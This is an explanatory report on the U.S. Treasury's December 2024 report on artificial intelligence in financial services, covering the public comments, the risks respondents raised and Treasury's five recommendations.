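# The U.S. Treasury's December 2024 report on artificial intelligence in financial services

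## The June 2024 request for comments and what firms said about their use of AI

On 19 December 2024 the U.S. Department of the Treasury published *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (Jensen and Laxton, 2024), a 36-page report on how financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) and the risks involved. Its lead authors were two Treasury policy advisers. The report summarised 103 letters from banks, technology companies, consumer groups and others, and added five recommendations from Treasury. The letters answered the U.S. Treasury's *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A request for information (RFI) is a public notice in which an agency asks for written comments. Neither the RFI nor the report created any rules.

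Treasury could not have written most of the relevant rules, because several federal and state agencies share the regulation of American finance. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervise banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees securities markets, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees consumer finance. The states regulate insurance and license many nonbanks, such as online lenders and payment companies. Treasury has some direct power, chiefly over money laundering, and its Secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), where the regulators meet. Otherwise, it coordinates, studies and recommends, so banks had no legal duty to follow the December report.

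### How Treasury came to ask

Treasury had already examined AI in a November 2022 report on how nonbanks were changing competition in consumer finance. Treasury concluded that many of these firms' products relied on AI, which might help the firms lend to more people. It also concluded that the firms' demand for consumer data was unprecedented and created risks of privacy violations and discrimination.

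President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, gave Treasury 150 days to publish a report on how financial firms should manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) came out on 27 March, a day before the deadline. It drew on 42 interviews, most of them with financial firms, their trade associations and their suppliers. Some of the firms doubted that their existing risk controls would cover generative AI, and they seemed to be adopting it slowly. Treasury cautioned that the interviews recorded perceptions and were not an authoritative measure of actual use. It also left several large topics for later study, including consumer protection, financial stability and the adequacy of regulation.

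The June 2024 RFI covered the remaining topics, but the December report left some of them out. Respondents wrote about cybersecurity and financial stability, but Jensen and Laxton explained in a footnote that Treasury had written or contributed to separate work on both: the March report, FSOC's annual reports, and a November 2024 study by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators. The December report has only a few sentences on AI-driven bank runs.

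### The request and its definition of AI

Treasury published the request for information (RFI) on 12 June 2024 and asked for comments by 12 August. It asked 19 questions in three parts. The first four covered the AI that firms were using and whether small firms could get access to it. The next thirteen covered benefits and risks, twelve of them under the heading of risk. The last two covered what government should do and whether differences between jurisdictions caused problems. Respondents could answer as many questions as they liked.

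Treasury asked for data and specific examples where possible. It also warned commenters that it would generally post every letter online, and told them to leave out confidential information, including anything confidential from their dealings with supervisors. This limited what the replies could contain, since a bank could not, for example, disclose how an examiner had judged its models.

The first question was whether Treasury had defined AI properly. It had taken the definition from federal statute, as the executive order did. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives humans have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Treasury interpreted this to cover a wide range of tools that turn data into outputs, including outputs as simple as a forecast or a statistical relationship. On that reading, AI probably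 includes the kind of credit-scoring regression that lenders have run for decades, as well as chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge quantities of text how to produce more of it.

Many respondents supported the definition but suggested that Treasury also consider those used by the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Those two definitions are almost identical, and both depend on whether a system infers from its input how to generate an output. Other respondents objected that the American definition was too broad and would subject ordinary statistical models to rules meant for newer technology.

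The American Bankers Association (ABA), a trade group for U.S. banks of all sizes, responded jointly with 21 state associations. In *Response to Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks*, Miller (2024) told Treasury on their behalf that ABA members generally agreed with the statutory definition of AI, though some thought the OECD's was better. Miller's main point was that a definition that works for discussion may not work in a law. Miller argued that software falls along a spectrum and it is not always simple to say whether a given program is AI, so rules should apply to the activity, such as lending, and to its risks.

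Jensen and Laxton said the "ubiquity" of AI in virtually every function of financial firms was among the most significant things they learned from the letters. The disputed definition of AI was so wide that this finding was to be expected.

### What firms reported

The finding is more informative when traditional AI is separated from generative AI. Traditional AI predicts or classifies new cases using a statistical model fitted to past cases with known outcomes. It can estimate the chance that a borrower will default, for example, or flag a card payment. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or code based on what it learned in training. It takes far more data, computing power and money to build, which is one reason many firms buy it from outside suppliers. It can also produce false statements in a confident tone, known as hallucinations. A bank can check last year's default predictions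 against the defaults that occurred, but it has no similarly ready way to check a paragraph of advice.

Most of the established AI uses described in the letters were traditional. In lending, respondents described machine-learning models that weigh "alternative data", information that credit files normally lack, such as rent payments, utility bills and geolocation. Lenders hope to use it to reach borrowers who have no credit history. The models make it practical to process such records in bulk, though Jensen and Laxton acknowledged that a lender could read a rent record without machine learning. Banks also use AI to help set loan amounts and prices, according to Miller.

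Investment firms reported using robo-advisers, which give clients automated, personalised investment advice, and using models to look for patterns in markets, improve trade execution and weigh risk against return. Property and casualty insurers said they analysed claims in real time to catch inconsistencies, used automation to pay claims faster, and forecast losses from catastrophic weather. Life insurers used AI in pricing, marketing and underwriting. Payment companies analysed point-of-sale data to make recommendations to shoppers.

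Fraud detection is among the oldest uses of AI in finance. According to Miller, it goes back several decades in digital payments. The models learn how a customer usually pays and flag departures from the pattern. Similar models search transactions for signs of money laundering and help banks verify who their customers are, as the Bank Secrecy Act requires. One large firm told Treasury's interviewers for the March 2024 report that, by its own estimate, models trained on its records had cut fraud by 50%. Treasury also uses machine learning to speed up its search for Treasury check fraud, and Jensen and Laxton credited this with $1 billion in recoveries, which is Treasury's own figure.

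Firms used generative AI mainly in the back office, and much of this use was experimental. They used it to collate evidence for investigators, draft and file the resulting reports, transcribe audio, keep records and search documents. Miller added several uses that banks were trying or considering, including helping programmers, drafting internal policies, writing marketing copy, and summarizing customer calls for the next employee handling the case. According to the letter, however, banks had not deployed generative AI "at scale" as of August 2024, and the idea that it would let them lend to people they had previously turned down was "still theoretical".

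### Why firms kept generative AI away from customers

Many of the largest banks already ran chatbots. Miller explained that the common kind responds to certain keywords with fixed text, so the bank knows in advance everything the chatbot can tell a customer. An LLM instead writes a new answer each time. Respondents feared that inaccurate, inconsistent or incomplete answers would expose a bank to liability and damage its reputation. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia had held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its chatbot gave a passenger. Banks took care to keep even older chatbots from negotiating rates or giving financial advice.

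Internal uses carry less of this danger because an employee can catch the model's mistakes before they reach a customer. A contact-centre worker can discard a bad summary, and a programmer can reject bad code. Uncertainty about regulators was also a factor, as banks were still working out what examiners expected of generative AI, and the CFPB had already published an advisory on the risks of chatbots.

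Miller cited the banks' caution in their favor, arguing that nonbanks are not subject to many of the same obligations and so "may be less mindful of the risks". That may well be right, but the argument comes from an association whose members compete with those nonbanks.

### How far the evidence goes

Jensen and Laxton wrote that 78% of financial firms were implementing generative AI for at least one use, and that 86% expected it to bring a significant or moderate increase in the number of models they keep. These figures make the report's account of generative AI look firmer than it is, because Treasury didn't measure them itself. Respondents had quoted them from surveys by others, and the details are in a footnote.

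The 78% comes from a 2024 survey by IBM, which sells AI to banks. IBM surveyed 600 bank executives worldwide, so the "financial firms" in the report's main text were banks, many of them not American. A bank with a single project counted toward the 78%. IBM put only 8% in the group introducing generative AI systematically across the enterprise.

The 86% figure is older and based on much less evidence. It comes from a 2023 survey of 65 firms by the Institute of International Finance, a trade association, with the accounting firm EY, so it represents about 56 firms. It reflects what firms expected, so it could include firms that had not deployed any AI.

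On this reading, IBM's 78% figure is consistent with the ABA's phrase "not deployed at scale." Most of the surveyed banks were experimenting with the technology, but few were using it extensively.

The letters are a different sort of evidence because writing was voluntary and open to anyone, and many of those who wrote had a product to sell or a rule to promote or prevent. Jensen and Laxton named the kinds of sender (financial firms, consumer advocates, technology providers, financial technology companies, trade associations, consultants) but did not give a count for each. A count might mislead, since one letter was sent on behalf of 22 banking associations and another came from the CFPB, a regulator. The report also uses "respondent" for people who gave feedback directly to Treasury staff, outside the public file. The summary attributes most points to "some", "many" or "several" respondents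 and seldom names them, so a reader cannot easily tell a bank's description of its own systems from a vendor's description of its customers' systems.

Comment letters can show that firms use AI for a particular purpose. If property insurers report running claims through a model, then some insurers do. The letters are also good evidence of what firms worry about and how they argue. They do not show what share of insurers use AI this way, and they are weak evidence that the models work, because nobody audited the accounts and a firm whose model had failed had little reason to say so in a public letter.

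### Adoption by 2026

Later official statistics provide some of the missing shares. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses were using AI as of 3 May 2026, compared with 19.8% of businesses nationally. Use in the sector had not changed significantly since December, and roughly 39% of its businesses expected to use AI within six months.

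The Census rate of a third and IBM's 78% measure different things. The Census rate gives a two-person insurance agency the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, shows that use was much higher among very large firms, reaching 50% to 60% in finance, information and professional services between November 2025 and January 2026.

These numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2024 because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that the bureau had previously asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, which should capture more of the back-office work so prominent in the letters. On the old question, only about 10% of all U.S. businesses reported using AI in late 2025, according to the Minneapolis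 Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, double the share in mid-2024, when the RFI was open.

Most U.S. banks now see doing nothing about AI as the greater risk, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026), although they are still adopting it cautiously and unevenly.

British figures are more useful for comparing the use of traditional and generative AI. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed financial firms every two years since 2022. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms were using AI, and 17% of uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which generative AI is built. Two years later, 86% of firms were using AI, and generative AI accounted for 56% of reported AI systems, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*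 (2026). The regulators cautioned against direct comparison because the firms and the scope of the survey had changed. The categories "foundation models" and "generative AI" also differ slightly. Still, a rise from about a sixth to more than half is hard to attribute to sampling. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts worldwide adoption at 75% for classical machine learning and 71% for generative AI, which is past the "early stages" that respondents described in 2024.

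Their reluctance to use the technology with customers has changed less. In the 2026 British survey, 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. DIGIT reported that 80% had deployed them, but only 16% used them for automated customer communications. No more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within the coming year.

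## The risks the report describes, from customer data to fraud

Jensen and Laxton sorted the risks respondents raised in their letters into six groups: data, bias and explainability, harm to consumers, concentration, outside suppliers, and illicit finance. Financial firms already knew most of these risks, but Jensen and Laxton concluded that AI could amplify them and that existing law applied but might need strengthening. Respondents largely agreed about the dangers but disagreed about whether the rules of 2024, some of which have since changed, were enough.

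### Customer data

Errors in training data carry over into the model. An attacker can also plant errors in the data, a tactic called data poisoning. For instance, someone who got stolen-card payments recorded as legitimate could cause a fraud-detection model to let similar payments through.

Banks already had guidance on data quality. The model risk management guidance, which the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017, calls for a "rigorous assessment of data quality and relevance". It covers only banks, and some respondents wanted it to cover nonbanks too. A bank can write data standards into its contract with a nonbank supplier, but some respondents doubted that the bank could enforce them once the data had left its systems.

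The main federal privacy law for finance is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. It bars certain financial firms from giving a customer's nonpublic personal information to unaffiliated companies unless they have told the customer and the customer has not opted out. Even customers who opt out cannot stop all sharing, because the Act has exceptions, including for disclosures the law requires, disclosures a firm needs to make to provide its product, and certain kinds of marketing.

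Several respondents wanted an opt-in rule, under which silence would count as refusal. Others replied that tighter rules would make it harder to build models, particularly if firms could not train on customer data or had to remove it from models already trained. Removal is technically difficult because training spreads each record's influence across the whole model. Deleting a record from the database leaves that influence in place, and the surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record.

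Even opt-in consent means little if a customer has no comparable product to turn to, so some respondents preferred limits on how much data firms may collect. Such limits would also reduce what a breach could expose. In *Comments of National Consumer Law Center*, a letter from a non-profit that works for low-income consumers, Williamson (2024) argued that firms should not penalise people who withhold consent.

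Many newer state privacy laws exempt data that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers, and the CFPB concluded in November 2024 that this could leave financial data less protected than other consumer data. Some respondents wanted to keep the exemptions, while others wanted one framework for every industry. Miller, writing for the banks, blamed the mixture of state and federal rules for uneven protection and high compliance costs, and asked that any general federal AI law override state requirements.

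A few respondents suggested technical remedies. Federated learning trains a shared model across several firms without pooling their records, and synthetic data replaces real customer records with artificial ones. Both can protect privacy but don't correct errors in the original records.

### Bias in credit models

A lender's records reflect any past discrimination. If a bank once refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, its records contain few repaid loans there, and a model trained on them has little evidence that such loans are safe. Leaving race out of the data does not solve the problem, because other variables, alone or in combination, can stand in for it. Sparse records are another problem. Consumer Reports' *Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), the consumer group's letter to Treasury, cited research which found that mortgage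 predictions were less precise for minority and low-income applicants, partly because their credit histories were short.

A more accurate model can also help some members of a group and hurt others. Williamson cited a study of American mortgages by Andreas Fuster and colleagues. In the study, a machine-learning model predicted defaults better than the older method and approved more people overall, but it also gave some minority borrowers higher and more varied interest rates. The share of borrowers who gained was roughly 10 percentage points higher among white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers than among Black and white Hispanic borrowers.

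Such effects can be hard to spot, as shown by the case of Upstart, an online lender that also sells its underwriting technology to banks. The CFPB told the company in letters in 2017 and 2020 that it would not take enforcement action over the company's model, which Upstart said used more than 1,500 variables. Upstart had reported finding no unlawful disparity. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested the model with hypothetical applicants and found that it charged more to those who had attended community colleges or historically Black colleges. Upstart later accepted an outside monitor and changed how it used education data. Williamson faulted the CFPB for relying on the company's own tests. In its letter to Treasury, the CFPB acknowledged that its programmes giving individual firms special treatment had fallen short of their purpose.

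The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, for home loans, the Fair Housing Act apply whatever technology a lender uses. Both forbid lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. As regulators applied them in 2024, they also forbade unjustified disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms a protected group more than others. The test for disparate impact has three steps: determining whether the policy has this effect, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether another policy would serve that need with less harm. Such a policy is called a less discriminatory alternative.

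The CFPB told Treasury that lenders' testing should include searches for such alternatives. Machine learning makes the search easier because a developer can train many versions of a model with different variables or settings. Some techniques account for fairness during training. In one, a second model predicts each applicant's group from the first model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the first model until the second becomes less accurate.

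In this invented example, a lender builds model A, then drops some variables and retrains to get model B. It tests both models on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and on 10,000 past loans with known outcomes.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group 1 | 60% | 59% |
| Approval rate, group 2 | 42% | 50% |
| Group 2 rate divided by group 1 rate | 0.70 | 0.85 |
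| Past loans predicted correctly | 9,000 | 8,960 |

Model B approves 80 more people from group 2 and 10 fewer from group 1, and it makes 40 more mistakes on the past loans. Whether the lender has to adopt it depends on whether a model with 40 extra mistakes in 10,000 loans still serves the business need. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, the test was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means, which does not settle whether 40 extra mistakes are too many.

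Which fairness metric to use is also unsettled. The third row of the table is the adverse impact ratio, which changes when the lender moves its cutoff score, even if the model stays the same. Another common metric, the standardised mean difference, can compare the groups' average scores without using the cutoff. The adverse impact ratio would also not reveal the problem in the mortgage study, since model B could approve more people from group 2 while charging them more. A lender could search in good faith using one metric and then face an examiner who uses another.

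That explains why respondents who supported these searches asked regulators which metrics to use. Consumer Reports made the same request, partly to help small lenders that were unsure how to use AI responsibly. Miller also asked for clearer guidance but wanted flexibility, which would be difficult to combine with a fixed metric. Miller praised a 2024 rule on automated home valuations in which six agencies declined to prescribe a method.

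Respondents also disagreed about how much a search would achieve. Consumer Reports cited research for the claim that a less discriminatory algorithm exists "in almost all cases", because many models can perform a task equally well. Other respondents told Treasury that the techniques could be expensive and might not bring meaningful improvement. Both may be right, since a less discriminatory algorithm may narrow the gap only slightly. Many lenders cannot fill in the first two rows of the table because they do not collect applicants' demographic data.

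### Explaining a refusal and correcting the data

A lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Congress wanted this requirement to discourage discrimination and to let applicants correct mistakes. Saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The CFPB applied this duty to AI in two circulars. In May 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a complex model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. In September 2023 it added that a lender may not simply tick the nearest reason on the sample form. If a model marked someone down for where they shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of goods or the location of the business.

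Miller objected that the second circular conflicted with the CFPB's official commentary, which lets a lender give a reason such as "age of collateral" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. Williamson cited the same commentary in support of the circulars, because it requires lenders to disclose the real reason even if it looks odd. The conflict seems smaller than Miller suggested, because a lender could name the shop, as the circular asks, and the commentary would not require it to explain why shopping there predicts default. Miller also complained that the varying statements confused lenders and might discourage useful AI.

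Finding the real reason is a separate, technical problem. One popular method, SHAP, removes input variables in turn and measures how the model's result changes. Another, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to a single applicant's. Both produce approximations, and Consumer Reports warned that both methods work poorly when variables act in combination. The CFPB noted in the 2022 circular that lenders must be able to check such approximations, which may be impossible with the most opaque models.

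The alternative is to use a model simple enough for people to interpret directly, though it may be less accurate. Consumer Reports suggested choosing the method based on the stakes. It said approximate explanations might be enough for marketing, while credit decisions might require directly interpretable models.

An explanation can be accurate even when the data behind the decision is wrong. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers dispute errors in information used for certain credit decisions, and several respondents thought this was enough. Others pointed out that the Act does not cover all consumer data or every company that supplies it. The National Consumer Law Center had examined four data brokers in 2014 and found that their records were often wrong and that consumers had no easy way to challenge them. The CFPB, however, read the Act fairly broadly and told Treasury that it typically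 applies to companies that compile and sell fraud-risk scores.

### Chatbots and closed accounts

Some respondents wanted regulators to prevent errors like the one that made Air Canada liable by requiring accurate answers from chatbots, testing before launch, or even official approval of each customer-facing model. Others thought it was enough for firms to tell customers when they use AI in a decision about them. Firms also described technical precautions, such as having the model retrieve passages from approved documents before it answers, so that a reader can check the source.

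Chatbots can also fail customers without saying anything false. In a February 2024 survey of 2,035 American adults, Consumer Reports found that 58% of people who had used a chatbot did not get the help they wanted, compared with 21% of those who had dealt with a live representative. The survey measured frustration, not how often chatbots gave wrong answers. Miller replied that human employees make mistakes too, and that records of chatbot conversations can help a bank correct them.

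Fraud models can do more immediate damage, because a false alarm may cut people off from their money. Williamson gave two large examples. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had wrongly frozen or closed between 2011 and 2016, largely in reliance on an automated system. Bank of America froze about 350,000 unemployment benefit cards in California after reports of widespread fraud, including many that belonged to legitimate claimants. A judge later barred the bank from freezing these accounts based solely on an automated filter. These cases show that one faulty filter can affect many people. They do not establish that newer AI makes more such errors, and the Wells Fargo freezes began well before the current technology.

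Customers in this position have fewer rights than rejected borrowers. A deposit account is not credit, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not entitle them to a notice of reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act may entitle them to one if the bank relied on a consumer report. The law also bars banks from revealing that they have reported a customer to the government for suspicious activity.

Williamson proposed using the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which sets deadlines for correcting payment errors. If a bank blocks a withdrawal, regulators could treat this as an incorrect transfer of zero dollars, so the deadlines would apply. Williamson also warned that an approach centred on risks to financial institutions could sacrifice people's rights, and Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter to the Regulators* (2024) urged regulators to protect those rights as well as manage risks.

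### Suppliers and concentration

Many community banks buy ready-made AI because they lack the staff to build and maintain models, or enough data to train them. Regional and large banks buy it too, but they can often adapt it or have the supplier do so, and the largest also build some models themselves. A 2023 TransUnion survey of debt collectors, which Williamson cited, gives a rough idea of how much size matters. Among companies with a million accounts or more, 36% used AI, compared with 4% of those with fewer than 100,000.

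A bank remains responsible for a model it buys. Under the banking agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party risk management, banks should investigate a supplier before signing, negotiate suitable terms and monitor the supplier afterwards. Respondents generally thought the guidance covered many of the risks of AI, though some wanted additions on concentration and supply chains.

According to Miller, suppliers often make these checks impossible. They rarely help a bank validate their models, and often refuse contract terms requiring transparency, to protect trade secrets. A supplier may decline to say which variables a credit model uses, or to vouch for the model's accuracy if the bank wants some of them removed. The bank then cannot run the search for alternatives described above, and may have to drop the supplier. Some suppliers add AI to a product partway through a multi-year contract, and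 the bank finds out later. Small banks have little bargaining power, and even large ones struggle to negotiate with the biggest technology companies.

Banks had an interest in blaming their suppliers. Some other respondents warned instead that forcing developers to disclose too much could expose trade secrets and personal data or help attackers. Miller also criticised some bank examiners for expecting community bank staff to explain a model's software code when its inputs and results mattered more.

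Concentration risk arises when many firms depend on the same few suppliers. An outage at one AI developer could disrupt many banks at once. A shared error might be harder to notice than an outage, because every bank would be working from the same false assumption and nothing would appear to have broken. Some respondents also feared that similar models would lead investors to buy and sell at the same time. Switching suppliers is costly, so customers may stay with one they no longer want, a problem known as lock-in.

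The letters contained no measure of how concentrated the market was. The British surveys show that the use of generative AI has grown since then, which has probably increased the exposure because so many applications depend on a few foundation models.

Respondents proposed several remedies:

- **Disclosure labels.** Many supported better disclosure, and several liked the idea of a short standard label, like the nutrition label on food. This would save small banks some work, but it would not give them more suppliers to choose from.
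- **Certification.** An independent body could check a model once, so that each bank need not repeat the work. The FDIC had explored this idea in 2020, and Miller wanted to revive it.
- **Open-source models.** These could reduce dependence on a few developers. However, a developer may have tested the code for one purpose while the bank uses it for another, and the bank then needs the expertise it was short of in the first place.

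One respondent warned that a licensing requirement could make concentration worse. This is plausible because a large developer can spread the cost of a licence over far more customers than a small one can. Voluntary certification is less likely to have this effect, but if cautious banks all choose from the same short list of certified models, a flaw the certifier missed would affect them all.

### Fraud and false identities

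The last of the six groups concerns criminals' use of AI. Generative models can produce convincing identity documents, clone voices and write persuasive phishing messages in bulk. Criminals use them to open accounts under false names, trick customers into sending money, and talk call-centre staff into handing over someone else's account. Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned firms in November 2024 about fraud schemes that used deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Jensen and Laxton do not estimate the losses or show how often criminals succeed.

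Many of the identity checks banks make under the Bank Secrecy Act rely on things AI can now imitate, such as a photograph of a driving licence or a short video of a face. Respondents recommended stronger forms of digital identity. One is the passkey, which replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the customer's phone, unlocked by a fingerprint or face scan, and the bank holds the matching public key. Each pair works with only one online service, so it will not work on a fake bank website, and the customer has no password to give away.

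A passkey confirms that the person logging in has the device the account holder registered, but not that the account holder gave a true name when opening the account. It also offers little protection if someone can talk an employee into resetting the login. Miller therefore asked government to provide digital versions of official identity documents and let banks check a customer's details against government records.

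Stronger defences could worsen some of the other problems described in the letters. Respondents wanted standards that would let firms share transaction data to detect crime, which means sharing more of the customer data that others wanted to restrict. A more sensitive fraud filter will usually freeze more innocent customers' accounts. Stricter identity checks may also shut out people who lack standard documents. Williamson listed immigrants, survivors of domestic violence, people leaving prison and homeless people among those at risk. Banks seldom publish which documents they accept, so Williamson asked Treasury to name alternatives they could use.

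## What Treasury recommended in December 2024 and how it was received

Much of what respondents wanted from government depended on which regulators they already had. Banks wanted Congress to override state AI laws, insurers wanted to stay under state supervision, and fifteen state attorneys general wanted Treasury to leave state law alone. Jensen and Laxton settled none of these disputes. In four of their five recommendations, they mostly ask government and industry to keep coordinating, and in the other they ask firms to check that their AI is legal before using it.

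### What respondents asked for

Miller, writing for the banking associations, put two requests first. One was for any general federal AI law to override state requirements and spare banks from duties that duplicate existing ones. The other was for the banking agencies to update their model risk management guidance, but only after publishing a draft and taking public comments.

Banks had good reason to want the update. The 2011 guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, which covers a default score but not a paragraph written by a chatbot. For methods outside that definition, the guidance calls for a "rigorous control process" but gives little detail. Miller wanted the agencies to explain how a bank could judge whether a generative model was conceptually sound, which performance tests suited which kind of language model, and how little validation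 would be enough for a low-risk use.

Miller was more supportive of new regulation for other companies. In the letter, Miller asked the government to extend the banks' framework to nonbanks and to impose obligations directly on the companies that supply AI to banks. This would suit the ABA's members, but it is also a reasonable way to deal with secretive suppliers, because a rule that binds only the bank cannot make a supplier hand over its test results.

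The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers, investment banks and asset managers, argued that existing rules already covered AI and that regulators should add to them only if they found new risks those rules could not handle (*Request for Comment on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The one change SIFMA wanted was for federal law to override state AI laws for firms that the SEC or the bank regulators oversee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Treasury to hold more public roundtables before recommending anything. Treasury held one on insurance in September 2024.

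In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Comment by State of Tennessee* (2024), fifteen Republican attorneys general joined the trade groups in favoring light regulation but, unlike them, told Treasury not to try to override the state consumer protection and antitrust laws they enforce. They argued that those laws already cover a chatbot that deceives a customer. They also warned that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, citing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting. A trade group had estimated that the act cost multi-billion-dollar companies about 0.05% of revenue and companies with revenue below $20 million up to about 3%.

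Much of their letter, though, was about the Biden administration, which they accused of using financial oversight for political ends. Treasury had not proposed any AI regulations, but they told it not to use such regulations to promote racial "equity" or climate goals.

Several insurers told Treasury that state law was sufficient and that federal regulation of their AI was unwarranted. They cited a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' association, adopted in December 2023. Under the bulletin, decisions insurers make with AI must comply with existing insurance law. By December 2024, 18 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin.

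Consumer groups wanted firmer action. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Comment Letter to the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2024) called for rigorous testing before firms deploy AI, enforcement of existing rules, and new measures to prevent harm. The CFPB concentrated on enforcement, telling Treasury that consumer finance law has no exception for new technology and that firms should not use technology they cannot use lawfully. It argued that uniform enforcement also helps innovation because it gives firms less reason to spend money evading the law.

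The CFPB opposed regulatory "sandboxes", in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a firm testing a product. Some firms had advertised approvals from the CFPB's earlier programmes as official endorsements.

### The policy problems Treasury identified

Jensen and Laxton took three problems from the letters: uneven supervision, conflicting state laws and differing foreign rules.

A bank and an online lender may make the same kind of loan with the same model, but only the bank has examiners who check the model against the 2011 guidance. Respondents feared regulatory arbitrage, in which business moves to the firms with the lightest supervision. Jensen and Laxton gave no figures for how much lending had moved for this reason. The difference in supervision is well established, but how it affects the use of AI is unclear.

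Federal agencies had already published a good deal about AI, much of it reminding firms that existing law applied. Nine agencies issued a joint reminder in April 2024, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, issued its own two weeks before Treasury's report. The SEC had gone further in 2023 by proposing a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and investment advisers use predictive analytics.

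The evidence on state laws was mainly a count of bills. In 2023, legislators in 31 states introduced at least 191 bills related to AI in general, and 14 became law. Jensen and Laxton's examples are not strong evidence of conflict in banking either. Colorado and New York had addressed insurers, California's governor had ordered work on AI in state government, and California was still preparing AI rules under its privacy law. The Colorado AI Act of May 2024, which covers lending decisions, would have been a better example. SIFMA cited it, but Jensen and Laxton did not discuss it.

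Foreign rules create similar problems for firms that work across borders. Respondents said they might need separate governance, product development and supplier checks for each jurisdiction, which would make it harder to manage risk consistently across the firm. For example, the European Union's AI Act classifies most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and imposes special duties on it, while U.S. federal law has no such category.

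### The five recommendations

It is easy to mistake respondents' proposals for Treasury's. Jensen and Laxton gave one chapter the title "Key Recommendations Based on Summary of Responses", and it lists six actions that respondents wanted:

- common definitions of AI
- clearer standards for data
- wider consumer protections
- guidance on complying with current consumer law
- consistent federal standards, to reduce conflict between state laws
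- more collaboration between governments, regulators and industry

Treasury's own five recommendations come in the last chapter, "Potential Next Steps".

| Treasury's recommendation | Who would act | Most specific content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collaborate on consistent standards | Treasury, other governments, regulators, industry | Work further with the U.S. standards agency; develop short disclosure labels for AI products |
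| 2. Study gaps in regulation and harm to consumers | Agencies, regulators and firms, with one request to Congress | Examine the difference in supervision between banks and nonbanks; review consumer laws; clarify how to test for discrimination |
| 3. Improve risk management frameworks | Financial regulators | Explain how voluntary AI guidance fits with what examiners expect |
| 4. Share information | Agencies and industry | Build public-private partnerships; help small firms develop AI; monitor concentration among suppliers |
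| 5. Check AI against existing law | Financial firms | Review uses before deployment and periodically afterwards; correct any breach immediately |

None of the five recommendations mentions state law or a common definition of AI, so they don't address the bankers' request for a federal override. That presumably suited the attorneys general and the insurers. The third recommendation does go some way toward the updated model guidance the bankers also requested.

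The clearest suggestion to regulators concerns the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST wrote it for every industry and organised it around four tasks: setting up governance, mapping where a system will operate and whom it could affect, measuring the risks, and managing them. It applies to generative AI more easily than the 2011 guidance does. But respondents did not know whether following it would satisfy examiners. A bank could document a chatbot as NIST advises and then find that its examiner wanted a conventional model validation.

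Jensen and Laxton suggested that regulators update their guidance to explain how NIST's framework fits with their own expectations. Respondents had also asked Treasury and NIST to develop a version of the framework for finance. Treasury recommended "further coordination" with NIST but did not commit to producing one.

On consumer protection, Jensen and Laxton mostly left respondents' disagreements for later study. They suggested that agencies explore whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act let people understand how firms use their data, control who uses it and correct errors. They also wrote that regulators "could clarify" how to assess models for discrimination, including how to assess less discriminatory alternatives. They took no position on opt-in consent, official approval of chatbots or which fairness metric to use.

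Treasury gave a direct instruction only to firms, telling them to review their AI uses for legal compliance before deployment, repeat the review as needed, and take "immediate action" on any deficiency. That might mean updating their policies, changing the model or switching suppliers. Treasury could be this direct because the laws already applied to firms. Its instruction is close to the CFPB's position. Treasury asked for less than the Consumer Federation of America did, since a firm can complete a legal review without testing the system rigorously.

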